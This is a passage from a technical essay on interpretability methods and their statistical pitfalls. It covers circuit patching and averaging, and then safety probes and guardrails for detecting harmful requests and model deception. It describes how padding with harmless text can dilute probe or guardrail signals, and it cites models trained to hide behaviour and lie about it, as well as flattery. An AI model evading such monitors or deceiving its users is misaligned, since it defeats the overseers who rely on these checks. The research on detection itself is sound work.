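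They also grouped each feature's activating texts by the earlier components that contributed to the activation. Features had an average of 1.05 groups in layer 0 and 4.5 in layer 7. The exact numbers depend on the clustering settings, but they suggest that many features in the middle of the network still combine several causes in one number.

One way to check a description is to write new texts that fit it and see whether they activate the feature. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), one feature had been described as "third-person singular verbs", but texts written to match that description did not activate it. The feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. This check can expose descriptions that are too broad, but it would miss the problem with "legal contracts" in the invented example, because new contracts would activate the feature strongly. Finding the weaker responses to other formal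 writing requires examples from the whole range of activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses such examples, testing descriptions on texts from every quartile and on texts where only a similar feature is active.

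## Does circuit analysis avoid these problems?

Circuit analysis aims to identify the components a model needs to produce an answer. Researchers change components and measure the output, so changing a unit that merely correlates with a behaviour should not affect it. But they usually average the results over many prompts, and they often make the change by replacing a component's activation with an average.

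### Patching one pair of prompts

One of the best-studied circuits is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. It handles the indirect-object task, the kind of sentence that Munigety used. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give an example of a clean prompt and a corrupt one:

- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for"
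- Corrupt: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for"

The answer to the clean prompt is "Mary". The corrupt prompt has three different names, so no repetition singles out an answer.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three runs of activation patching. First, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and records the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" before the model converts scores to probabilities. Second, the researcher runs the model on the corrupt prompt and stores its activations. Third, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt again, but replaces one head's output with its output from the corrupt run and lets the later layers recompute. If the logit difference were 3.5 in the first run and 2.3 in the third, the effect of patching that head would be −1.2.

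Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by inserting a clean activation into the corrupt run, and this can give a different result. If two heads each supply enough information to produce "Mary", corrupting just one changes little, but restoring just one brings the answer back. This matters in GPT-2 small, where backup heads partly compensate when researchers disable the usual ones.

### A head that helps on half the prompts

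Nothing so far involves averaging, but the result applies to only one pair of prompts. To describe the task as a whole, researchers average the effects $I_i$ over $N$ pairs:

$$\bar{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i$$

Suppose a head raises the score of whichever name comes first. In some prompts in the standard data for this task, the answer is the name that comes first, and in others it is the name that comes second.

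| Names in order | Answer | Effect of patching the head |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | Mary | −1 |
| John, Mary, John | Mary | +1 |
| Sue, Tom, Tom | Sue | −1 |
| Tom, Sue, Tom | Sue | +1 |
| **Mean effect** | | **0** |
| **Mean absolute effect** | | **1** |

The head affects every answer, but its mean effect is zero because its causal effects for the two name orders cancel. In the earlier case, activation vectors cancelled because they pointed in different directions. Averaging the head's effects separately for each name order would reveal them.

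Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, measure this with a cancellation ratio:

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i I_i\right|}{\sum_i |I_i|}$$

It is 0 when all the effects have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely, as in the table. They report that the effects often cancel across prompts for the indirect-object task.

An average can also dilute an effect without cancelling it. Kramár and colleagues used 120 prompt pairs built from six names and noticed a few components that responded only to one name. If a component has an effect of −1.2 on the 20 pairs with "Michael" as the answer and no effect on the other 100, its mean effect is only −0.2.

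The mean absolute effect prevents cancellation, but it gives the same value to a head that always helps, a head that always hurts and the head in the table. It also counts small effects that depend on which corrupt prompt the researcher happened to choose. If such effects follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, their mean absolute value stays at about 0.4 however many prompts the researcher adds.

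### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching needs a separate run for every component and every pair. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a model from Google DeepMind. Attribution patching estimates all the effects for one pair from two forward runs and one backward pass. Let $a$ be a component's clean activation, $\delta$ the change that patching would make to it, and $M$ the output score. The estimate is

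$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M \cdot \delta$$

where the gradient $\nabla M$ gives the rate at which the score changes as each entry of $a$ changes. The backward pass computes this gradient for every component at once.

The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate up to the patched value. This can make it very inaccurate for attention. Suppose a head's attention to one token is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and patching changes $z$ from 6 to −2. The attention falls from 0.998 to 0.119, but the linear estimate predicts a fall of only 0.02 because the curve is almost flat at $z = 6$. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the network.

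They also found components whose estimated direct and indirect effects cancelled within a single prompt. A component affects the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly by changing what later layers do. Suppose its direct effect is +5 and its indirect effect is −4, for a total of +1. If the linear estimate puts the indirect effect at −5, an error of 25%, the estimated total is zero and the component drops off the list.

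Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the whole indirect effect in a 12-layer model passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5, and blocking any other gives zero, so the result is 5/11, or about 0.45. This is large enough for a researcher to notice the component and patch it properly, though it is not accurate. In Pythia-12B, two of the worst misses that GradDrop corrected were neurons whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects.

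GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs. The cancellation depends on the pair, so an estimate that vanishes on one pair usually survives on others, and averaging absolute estimates over prompts therefore helps with this problem. But GradDrop does not change what researchers are trying to estimate. Exact patching would still give +1 for the component in the example, because later layers really counteract most of its direct effect.

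Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in attribution patching to the layers after the patched component. They write the error as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, which describes how the gradient itself changes as $a$ changes. One additional backward pass gives the first term, which they add to the linear estimate. For large changes, they divide $\delta$ into several steps and correct each one.

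The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five components with the largest true effects. All three rows are for the indirect-object task.

| Model | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |

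In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. In GPT-2, it improved the ranking of a head in layer 4 that detects repeated names. Attribution patching ranked this head 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th, closer to its rank of 7th by true effect.

Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the linear estimate gives a warning score. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, most of them needlessly. Zhang and Wang argue that fixes at the component itself, such as recomputing attention, miss most of the error. They did not include the method of Kramár and colleagues in their main comparison, so it remains unclear how much better their own correction is.

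### What a mean activation leaves in place

To test a whole circuit, researchers keep its components intact and disable everything else by replacing the other activations with, for example, zeros, the activations from one corrupt prompt, or a mean over many corrupt prompts. "Interpretability in the Wild", which first described the indirect-object circuit, used means. For each token position, it averaged over prompts with three different names, using about seven examples per sentence template.

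A mean removes what varies between those prompts and keeps what they share. In all of them, the next word should be a name, so the mean can give later layers the information that a name comes next, but not which name. Zeros would remove both. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zeros to researchers who want the circuit to include the step that determines that the output is a name, and means to those who take that step as given.

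Miller and colleagues demonstrate the difference on a tiny transformer that outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". Its weights came from a written program instead of training. One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activations with those from another input therefore changes nothing, and the circuit seems not to need the connection. Replacing them with zeros destroys the position information. An earlier study had defined the correct circuit using zeros but searched for it using activations from other inputs, so its search algorithms appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

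Mean ablation can also insert false information. In the bilingual chatbot, the two language units average (0, 0), and the next layer outputs 0 for that value, as it does for a mismatch. Replacing the units' activations with their mean would therefore make the model treat every conversation as a mismatch.

The number of prompts in the mean matters too. Deviations shrink with the square root of the number of prompts averaged, so a mean over seven prompts still contains deviations about 38% as large as those of a single prompt, including traces of the wrong names. This may explain why, in Miller and colleagues' tests, the circuit performed better as they added prompts to the mean and worse when they inserted activations from a single corrupt prompt.

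### Faithful on average

Researchers call a circuit faithful if it behaves like the full model. For the indirect-object circuit, the original measure was

$$100 \times \frac{\text{mean logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{mean logit difference of the full model}}$$

and the result was 87%. Suppose the full model has the same logit difference on every prompt, and a circuit recovers 40% of it on half the prompts and 160% on the other half. The circuit would score a perfect 100% without matching the model on a single prompt.

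Miller and colleagues found that recovery varied widely between prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points. The circuit recovered more when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second. A few prompts gave values in the tens of thousands of percent. These extremes are less concerning because recovery, like Munigety's selectivity ratios, becomes huge when its denominator is close to zero. Here that happens when the full model barely prefers the right name.

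For the same reason, the order of averaging and dividing matters. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's mean by the full model's mean gives 89%, but averaging the two ratios, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores when they averaged the ratios.

The choice of what to disable also changed the score. The original team had described the circuit as a set of connections between components at particular token positions, but tested it by disabling whole components. When Miller and colleagues instead disabled the connections outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%. Where the score exceeded 100%, the circuit alone favored the right name more strongly than the full model did, so the parts left out must partly counteract it.

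To look for the worst cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, compared all the probabilities that a model and its circuit assign to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_{\text{tokens}} p \log \frac{p}{q}$$

where $p$ is the full model's probability for a token and $q$ is the circuit's. It is zero when the two agree completely. They tested three published circuits on a million combinations each, pairing 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupt ones.

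| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Next undescribed parameter in Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year ("from the year 1732 to 17") | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Many of the worst cases for the indirect-object circuit involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts. For the Python task, seven of the ten worst cases used the same corrupt prompt, which made the circuit predict a parameter called "file" that was not in the clean prompt.

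The circuit for years did better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. In those cases, the clean prompt had a late year, such as 94, and the corrupt prompt had 01, so the two prompts allowed very different answers.

The mean divergence for the indirect-object circuit, 5.15, is itself large. With natural logarithms, it equals the divergence when the model is certain of one token and the circuit gives that token a probability of 0.6%. The test may account for part of this, because its clean and corrupt prompts could differ in the place and the object, which the circuit was never supposed to carry information about. In the original data, the prompts differed only in their names.

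### Families of prompts

If one circuit fits some prompts badly, researchers can look for a separate circuit for each prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who did this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. They traced the flow of information in a single run, without patching. The circuits fell into families that corresponded to different sentence templates.

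The same head could also carry different internal signals in different templates while keeping its general role, such as copying a name to the output. A circuit that lists only heads and connections would not show these differences.

### Different circuits, same computation

Splitting the data can also create differences between circuits that mean little. Suppose a model has 20 pairs of interchangeable connections and needs only one from each pair. A search algorithm removes whichever connection in a pair seems slightly less important. If that choice is effectively random, two searches will each keep 20 connections, and on average the two circuits will share only 10 of 30 distinct connections, or a third, even though they compute the same thing.

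Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for this problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt was a sequence of unrelated words: five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. The model had to copy the target as its next word, and this rule was the same for rare and common words. The researchers drew the words from four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands.

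Running a search algorithm on three separate samples of prompts for each model and condition produced 75 circuits in total. The algorithm replaces one connection's activation at a time with its value from a corrupt prompt, and removes the connection if the output barely changes.

The first two columns of the table give the average overlap between circuits, as a percentage of all the connections in either circuit. The last two give the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers added the connections found in only one condition to those common to all five.

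| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain, same condition | Gain, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5 | 76.3 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9 | 55.7 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6 | 43.0 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8 | 46.5 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5 | 36.6 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlap by about 37%, but two circuits from the same band overlap by only about 38%. Someone who extracted just one circuit per band would miss the second figure and might conclude that the model processes rare words differently. Connections that seemed specific to one condition helped almost as much in the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization.

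The connections common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring a connection to appear in all five conditions therefore discards much of the circuit, because the search may select a different but equivalent connection in one of them.

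A more lenient test would have hidden this. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, even if the search selected only one. Under that test, the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions rose by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. In the largest model, the extra connections accounted for most of the accuracy, so the incomplete circuit looked nearly faithful.

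Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band. They also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six models, separate tests confirmed that the model used different components for each rule. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a difference in components, at least a large one in a small model built for the purpose.

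The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rare words. The circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others, which the researchers say explains the gap. In a second task, matching verbs to their subjects, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger. Connections still transferred well between bands, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The models did settle on rare words in later layers. The method kept or removed each connection at all token positions together, so it could have missed differences between bands that use the same connection at different positions.

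The families of prompts that Franco and colleagues found may still reflect real differences, since changing the order of the names changes the problem more than replacing common words with rare ones. Testing each family's circuit on the other families' prompts would help settle this, but according to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues did not run that test.

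## Can an average miss a brief or rare dangerous state?

The circuit for the indirect-object task recovered most of the model's average preference for the right name, but it behaved quite differently from the model on some prompts. In safety work, such exceptions can matter more than all the other cases. A model might plan to deceive its user during a few words of a long answer, or in one conversation out of thousands. A user might hide one harmful request in a large amount of code.

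### A few tokens in a long text

Suppose a probe gives every token a score. On ordinary tokens the scores are independent noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On $k$ of the text's $T$ tokens, a dangerous state adds $s$ to the score. The mean score then rises by $ks/T$, and the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{ks/T}{1/\sqrt{T}} = \frac{ks}{\sqrt{T}}$$

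With $s = 6$ and $k = 5$, the ratio is 3 in a text of 100 tokens but only 0.3 in a text of 10,000. The state is equally strong in both texts, and the ratio falls only because the longer one contains more ordinary tokens.

Length affects the maximum score much less. The largest of $T$ noise scores is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln T}$, or 3.0 for 100 tokens, 4.3 for 10,000 and 5.3 for a million, so a score of about 6 still stands out. But the maximum depends on a single token, so it discards evidence when a weak signal runs through the whole text. A signal of 0.1 on each of 10,000 tokens gives the mean a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 but raises the maximum by only 0.1.

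The table shows how many dangerous texts each rule would catch if the researcher set a separate threshold for each length so that 1% of harmless texts raise an alarm.

| Tokens in the text | Signal of 6 on five tokens: mean | Signal of 6 on five tokens: maximum | Signal of 0.1 on every token: mean | Signal of 0.1 on every token: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 100% | 9% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
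| 1,000,000 | 1% | 99% | 100% | 1.8% |

*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares the maximum with a pooled test that sums the squares of all $p$ measurements. If only one measurement contains a signal, the pooled test needs that signal to be about $p^{1/4}$, or 10 for 10,000 measurements. The maximum needs about 4.3, and a plain mean would need about 100. The pooled test is close to optimal when at least about $\sqrt{p}$ measurements contain a signal, here 100, and the maximum is optimal when at most about $p^{1/4}$ do, here 10. Between those numbers, a third test beats both by checking whether unusually many measurements exceed any of a range of thresholds. These results hold in the limit of large $p$, so the boundaries are only rough guides.

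Token scores in real text are correlated because the tokens of one text share a topic and style, and this weakens the case for the mean. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.01, the noise in the mean never falls below 0.1, however long the text is. The constant signal of 0.1 then has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 instead of 10.

### Long inputs to Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how this problem arose at Google DeepMind when they built probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes used activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team trained most of them on 3,175 prompts, nearly all short, and set each probe's alarm threshold using short prompts. They then tested the probes on very long prompts, made by adding whole code repositories to a short request. The harmless long prompts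 averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

The table gives error rates in percent for five of the probes. An attention probe computes a weighted mean over tokens and learns which tokens should get more weight. It does this in several parallel "heads".

| Probe | How it combines tokens in the test | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
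|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Linear | Maximum of a moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Attention | Weighted mean | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention | Maximum for each head | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Rolling attention | Maximum of weighted means over ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The two linear probes learned their weights in the same way, with a mean over tokens, but then combined the scores differently. So did the two plain attention probes. On short prompts, the method of combining scores made little difference to how many attacks a probe missed, but on long prompts a probe missed nearly all of them or nearly none, depending on the method.

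Both kinds of failure come from using one threshold for all text lengths. In the invented example, thresholds of 0.23 for the mean and 3.72 for the maximum each give 1% false alarms on texts of 100 tokens. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the five dangerous tokens raise the mean by only 0.003, so it stays far below its threshold. The maximum gives false alarms on 63% of harmless texts of that length, because at least one of the 10,000 noise scores exceeds 3.72.

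Learned weights delay the dilution but don't prevent it, because they must add up to one. Suppose an attention probe gives each of five dangerous tokens 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. Together, the five tokens get 89% of the weight in a text of 100 tokens, 7% in a text of 10,000 and 0.08% in a text of 900,000.

The rolling attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments, averages within short windows and then takes the highest window average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had used a simpler version without the attention weights. Tokens outside a window cannot dilute its average, and averaging inside it reduces the noise. If a signal of 3 standard deviations appears on five consecutive tokens out of 10,000, then at 1% false alarms the plain maximum catches it about 18% of the time, while the maximum over five-token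 windows catches it at least 97% of the time. However, windows can miss a spike on a single token. A spike of 6 standard deviations falls to 2.7 after averaging over five tokens, which is lower than the noise reaches elsewhere in the text.

An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked. It missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, but its training cost 22 times as much. Better pooling did not help much against disguised attacks. The rolling attention probe missed 42% of short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

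### Dilution inside a language model

Companies also use separate language models, called guardrails, to read a text and judge whether it is safe. These models average over tokens even without an explicit averaging step, because attention is itself a weighted average. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 guardrails on the result. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of harmful texts the guardrails caught fell from 76% to 25%.

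Longer texts might be harder for reasons other than dilution, so the researchers also filled the same lengths with copies of the harmful passage. The share caught then fell only from 85% to 67.5%. In the six guardrails they examined more closely, attention from the final token to the harmful passage dropped by a factor of 3 to 5 when the rest of the text was harmless. Shortening the text raised detection from 48% to 70% when the researchers kept only the harmful passage, but lowered it to 24% when they kept an equal amount of random harmless text instead.

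One of their remedies, which resembles the rolling windows, splits a text into chunks and checks each one. This raises the share of harmful words in the chunk that contains them. With settings adapted to the length of the text, the method improved the average result of six guardrails by 22%.

### When the maximum does worse

The maximum over tokens is reliable only if the scores of single tokens are. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token of a text and applied them to every token. Taking the maximum score was worse than using the last token's score in all six comparisons, and it lowered the AUC on truthfulness by up to 0.10. A direction that works at the end of a text may respond to something else in the middle, and the maximum selects the most extreme of these irrelevant responses.

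Training can make the maximum over tokens more useful than the mean for detecting false answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared pooling before and after a small network had processed each token. On raw activations, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of twelve settings. Taking the maximum of each raw unit separately can combine unit 1 from one token with unit 2 from another, producing a vector that occurs at no token. After the small network had learned features for single tokens, the maximum did better than the mean in all twelve settings. On one question set, the maximum's AUC rose from 0.880 to 0.937, while the mean's hardly changed.

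Even with suitable training, one odd token can set off an alarm. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic therefore averaged their probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training. They also focused the training on the most suspicious positions. Each change reduced the share of recorded jailbreaks the probe missed, and combining them reduced it most.

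In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) averaged the eight highest-scoring windows so that a prediction would need support from several. But a new 16-token window starts at every token, so a single spike falls into sixteen windows and can raise all eight by itself. He, Sel and colleagues add a penalty for uneven scores in harmless conversations, which should help. They warn that an attacker who knows about the probe could insert harmless text to dilute the signal.

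*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) treats a probe's scores as a time series and records their maximum and variance as well as their mean, along with where they peak and how long they stay high. The additional measurements distinguish a brief spike from a weak constant signal that has the same mean.

### One conversation in a thousand

Averaging over inputs dilutes rare states just as averaging over tokens dilutes brief ones. If a feature is active in a share $p$ of conversations, with average strength $a$ when active, and is zero otherwise, its average is

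$$\bar{s} = p\,a$$

A feature with an activation of 10 in one conversation out of 1,000 and zero elsewhere has an average of 0.01. So does a feature with an activation of 0.02 in half of all conversations and zero elsewhere. The first might represent a plan to deceive and the second a slight preference for formal language, but they rank equally by average activation. A brief state affects the average even less. If a state adds 6 to a feature's activation on five tokens of a 1,000-token conversation, and only one conversation in 1,000 contains it, the average over all tokens rises by 0.00003.

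Suppose a researcher compares the average readings of two models, and only one of them ever enters the rare state with strength 10. If readings vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 1, then a comparison of $N$ conversations per model has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, a difference of about

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}$$

Detecting a difference of 0.01 between averages requires more than 150,000 conversations per model. Counting conversations with a reading above 6 would be far easier. Ordinary readings exceed 6 in about one in a billion conversations, while readings in the dangerous state almost always do. About 3,000 conversations give a 95% chance of including at least one with the dangerous state.

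Features can be rarer than this. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) ran a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features per layer on 10 million tokens of text. On average, 30% of a layer's features fired no more than 200 times, or at most once per 50,000 tokens, and 15% never fired. An average of zero for one of those features doesn't show what happens when it fires.

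Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) kept rare features visible in *Anatomy of Post-Training* by summarising each feature by its maximum activation in a text or by how often it fired, instead of by its mean activation. They wanted to predict what a model would learn from Dolci, a dataset that pairs a preferred answer to each prompt with a rejected one. In one analysis, they used the maxima to group prompts with similar features, then looked within each group for features that were stronger in the preferred answers. In another, they used firing frequencies to look for such differences across the whole dataset.

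The groups often made up only about 0.1% of the data. In one group of physics questions, the preferred answers tended to flatter the user. In another group, on sensitive subjects, they tended to include links, and when a model trained on the data produced such links, it almost always invented them. Bhalla and colleagues note that a global analysis may miss such behaviours. However, their predictions for these groups explained 58% of the variance in how features changed after training, compared with 90% for the global analysis.

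A feature's maximum activation doesn't show how often the feature is active, and its frequency doesn't show how strong the activation is. Reporting both would distinguish the two features with an average of 0.01, since one has a maximum of about 10 and a frequency of 0.1%, and the other has a maximum of about 0.02 and a frequency of 50%.

### Reading "no difference in average activation"

If a study finds no difference in average activation between two conditions, the model may not have the dangerous state. The state may also have been too rare or too brief to change the average measurably, or equally common in both conditions. To judge between these explanations, a reader needs to know how large an effect the study could have detected.

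With 500 conversations per condition and a standard deviation of 1, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.18. The difference a state produces in the average is its frequency multiplied by its strength, so the study would probably detect a state with a strength of 10 if it occurred in 1.8% of conversations, or one with a strength of 2 if it occurred in 9%. It would almost certainly miss the state that occurs in one conversation out of 1,000. A confidence interval is more informative than "not significant". If the difference is 0.02, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.14, a state with a strength of 10 could still occur in 1.4% of conversations.

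Studies that count cases need a similar limit. If a detector catches a share $c$ of true cases and finds none in $N$ randomly chosen conversations, the true frequency is below about $3/(cN)$ with 95% confidence. For 3,000 conversations, this is 0.1% for a perfect detector and 0.2% for one that misses half the cases. The same limit applies to zeros in error tables. The attention probe that took the maximum for each head missed 0% of long attacks, but almost all the published miss rates for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests that the test set had 231 long attacks. If so, the true miss rate could be as high as 1.3%.

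These limits apply only to the kind of conversations that the study sampled. If a model enters a dangerous state only after a secret phrase, a sample without that phrase, however large, will not contain the state. The frequency also depends on the mix of subjects. Suppose a state occurs in 10% of conversations about one subject and in no others. If that subject makes up 1% of the sample, the state's overall frequency is 0.1%, but it would be 10% in a product used only for that subject. Researchers who report a null result should therefore list which subjects, languages, text lengths and kinds of attack the inputs covered, how many inputs there were of each, and how this mix compares with actual use.

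A model in use can also receive far more queries than any test includes. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries has only a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000, but would appear about a thousand times in a billion queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks from the extremes instead of the average. They measure the probability that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, then track how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. The growth was regular enough to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. These forecasts assume that later queries resemble the earlier ones.

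## Can an average report a dangerous state that is not there?

A probe can also give a false alarm. Suppose a researcher wants to detect lying. Chatbots seldom lie when asked ordinary questions, so the researcher tells a model to play a con artist and collects its lies, then collects honest answers from the same model in its usual role. The two sets differ in lying, but also in instructions, topic, tone and fictional framing. The difference between their mean activations reflects all of these differences.

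In an invented layer, unit 1 tracks lying and unit 2 tracks fiction. The honest answers average (0, 0) and the con artist's lies average (2, 4), so the difference of means is (2, 4). Scaling it to length 1 and taking dot products gives these scores:

| Text | Lying | Fiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer, usual role (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie by the con artist (training) | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
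| Honest remark by a detective in a story | 0 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Lie to a user in an ordinary conversation | 2 | 0 | 0.9 |

With a threshold halfway between the two training scores, the probe flags the honest detective and misses the real lie. It would still separate any number of new con artists from ordinary honest answers, but so would a probe on a layer that did not represent lying, where the difference would be (0, 4). If the researcher took the honest examples from fictional characters instead, the difference in the original layer would be (2, 0).

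### A probe trained on instructions

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) presents a deception probe that has been tested many times. As von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the probe was trained on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The same statements followed both instructions, so their content cancels out and only the effects of the instruction remain. Those may include an intention to deceive, but also the effect of simply having the word "dishonest" in the prompt. The researchers supplied the statements, so the model told no lies of its own in these examples.

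The probe is a logistic regression trained on activations at single tokens. It scores a new answer by averaging over all the answer's tokens. The researchers chose a threshold meant to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests, and reported that the probe then caught 96% of the lies in a set of role-play scenarios.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code pooled the tokens of all the ordinary answers and took the 99th percentile of their scores. It should have averaged the token scores within each answer first, then taken the 99th percentile of those averages. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

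Differences in length could explain such a large effect. Suppose 98 of 100 harmless answers have 200 tokens each and score about 0, while the other two have five tokens each and score 3. The two short answers make up 2% of the answers but only 0.05% of the tokens, so they barely affect the pooled percentile. The pooled threshold would then be too low, which would make detection look better and cause more false alarms than intended.

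Probes of this kind did less well in broader tests. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) includes lies that models told because of a prompt and lies that they learned in fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues report that the probes performed close to chance in many of its settings.

Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide something. One treated the user as a woman, using feminine forms in French translations, but denied knowing the user's gender. They retrained the probe for each model and measured balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. The median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the hidden behaviours, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The scores therefore still carried some information about lying, but the threshold from ordinary chat was in the wrong place. A threshold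 that flagged 1% of honest answers caught only about 5% of lies.

Both fine-tuning and prompting can cause this. When the researchers used a prompt to make an ordinary model hide the user's gender, the probe's balanced accuracy was again about 0.5, and its AUC was 0.68.

### Truth or obedience?

Von Klinski and colleagues tested how much such probes depend on confounds. They asked three models factual questions, first in the usual assistant role and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, which gave 8,916 answers. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which prompt was used. In the second, the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt.

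A third test paired correct answers that broke an instruction with wrong answers that followed it. For example, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer was "(13)", in round brackets, and the wrong one was "[11]".

The table gives AUCs for six probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Below 0.5, a probe tended to rank false answers above true ones.

| What the training examples contrasted | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
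|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive characters | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest answers and lies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
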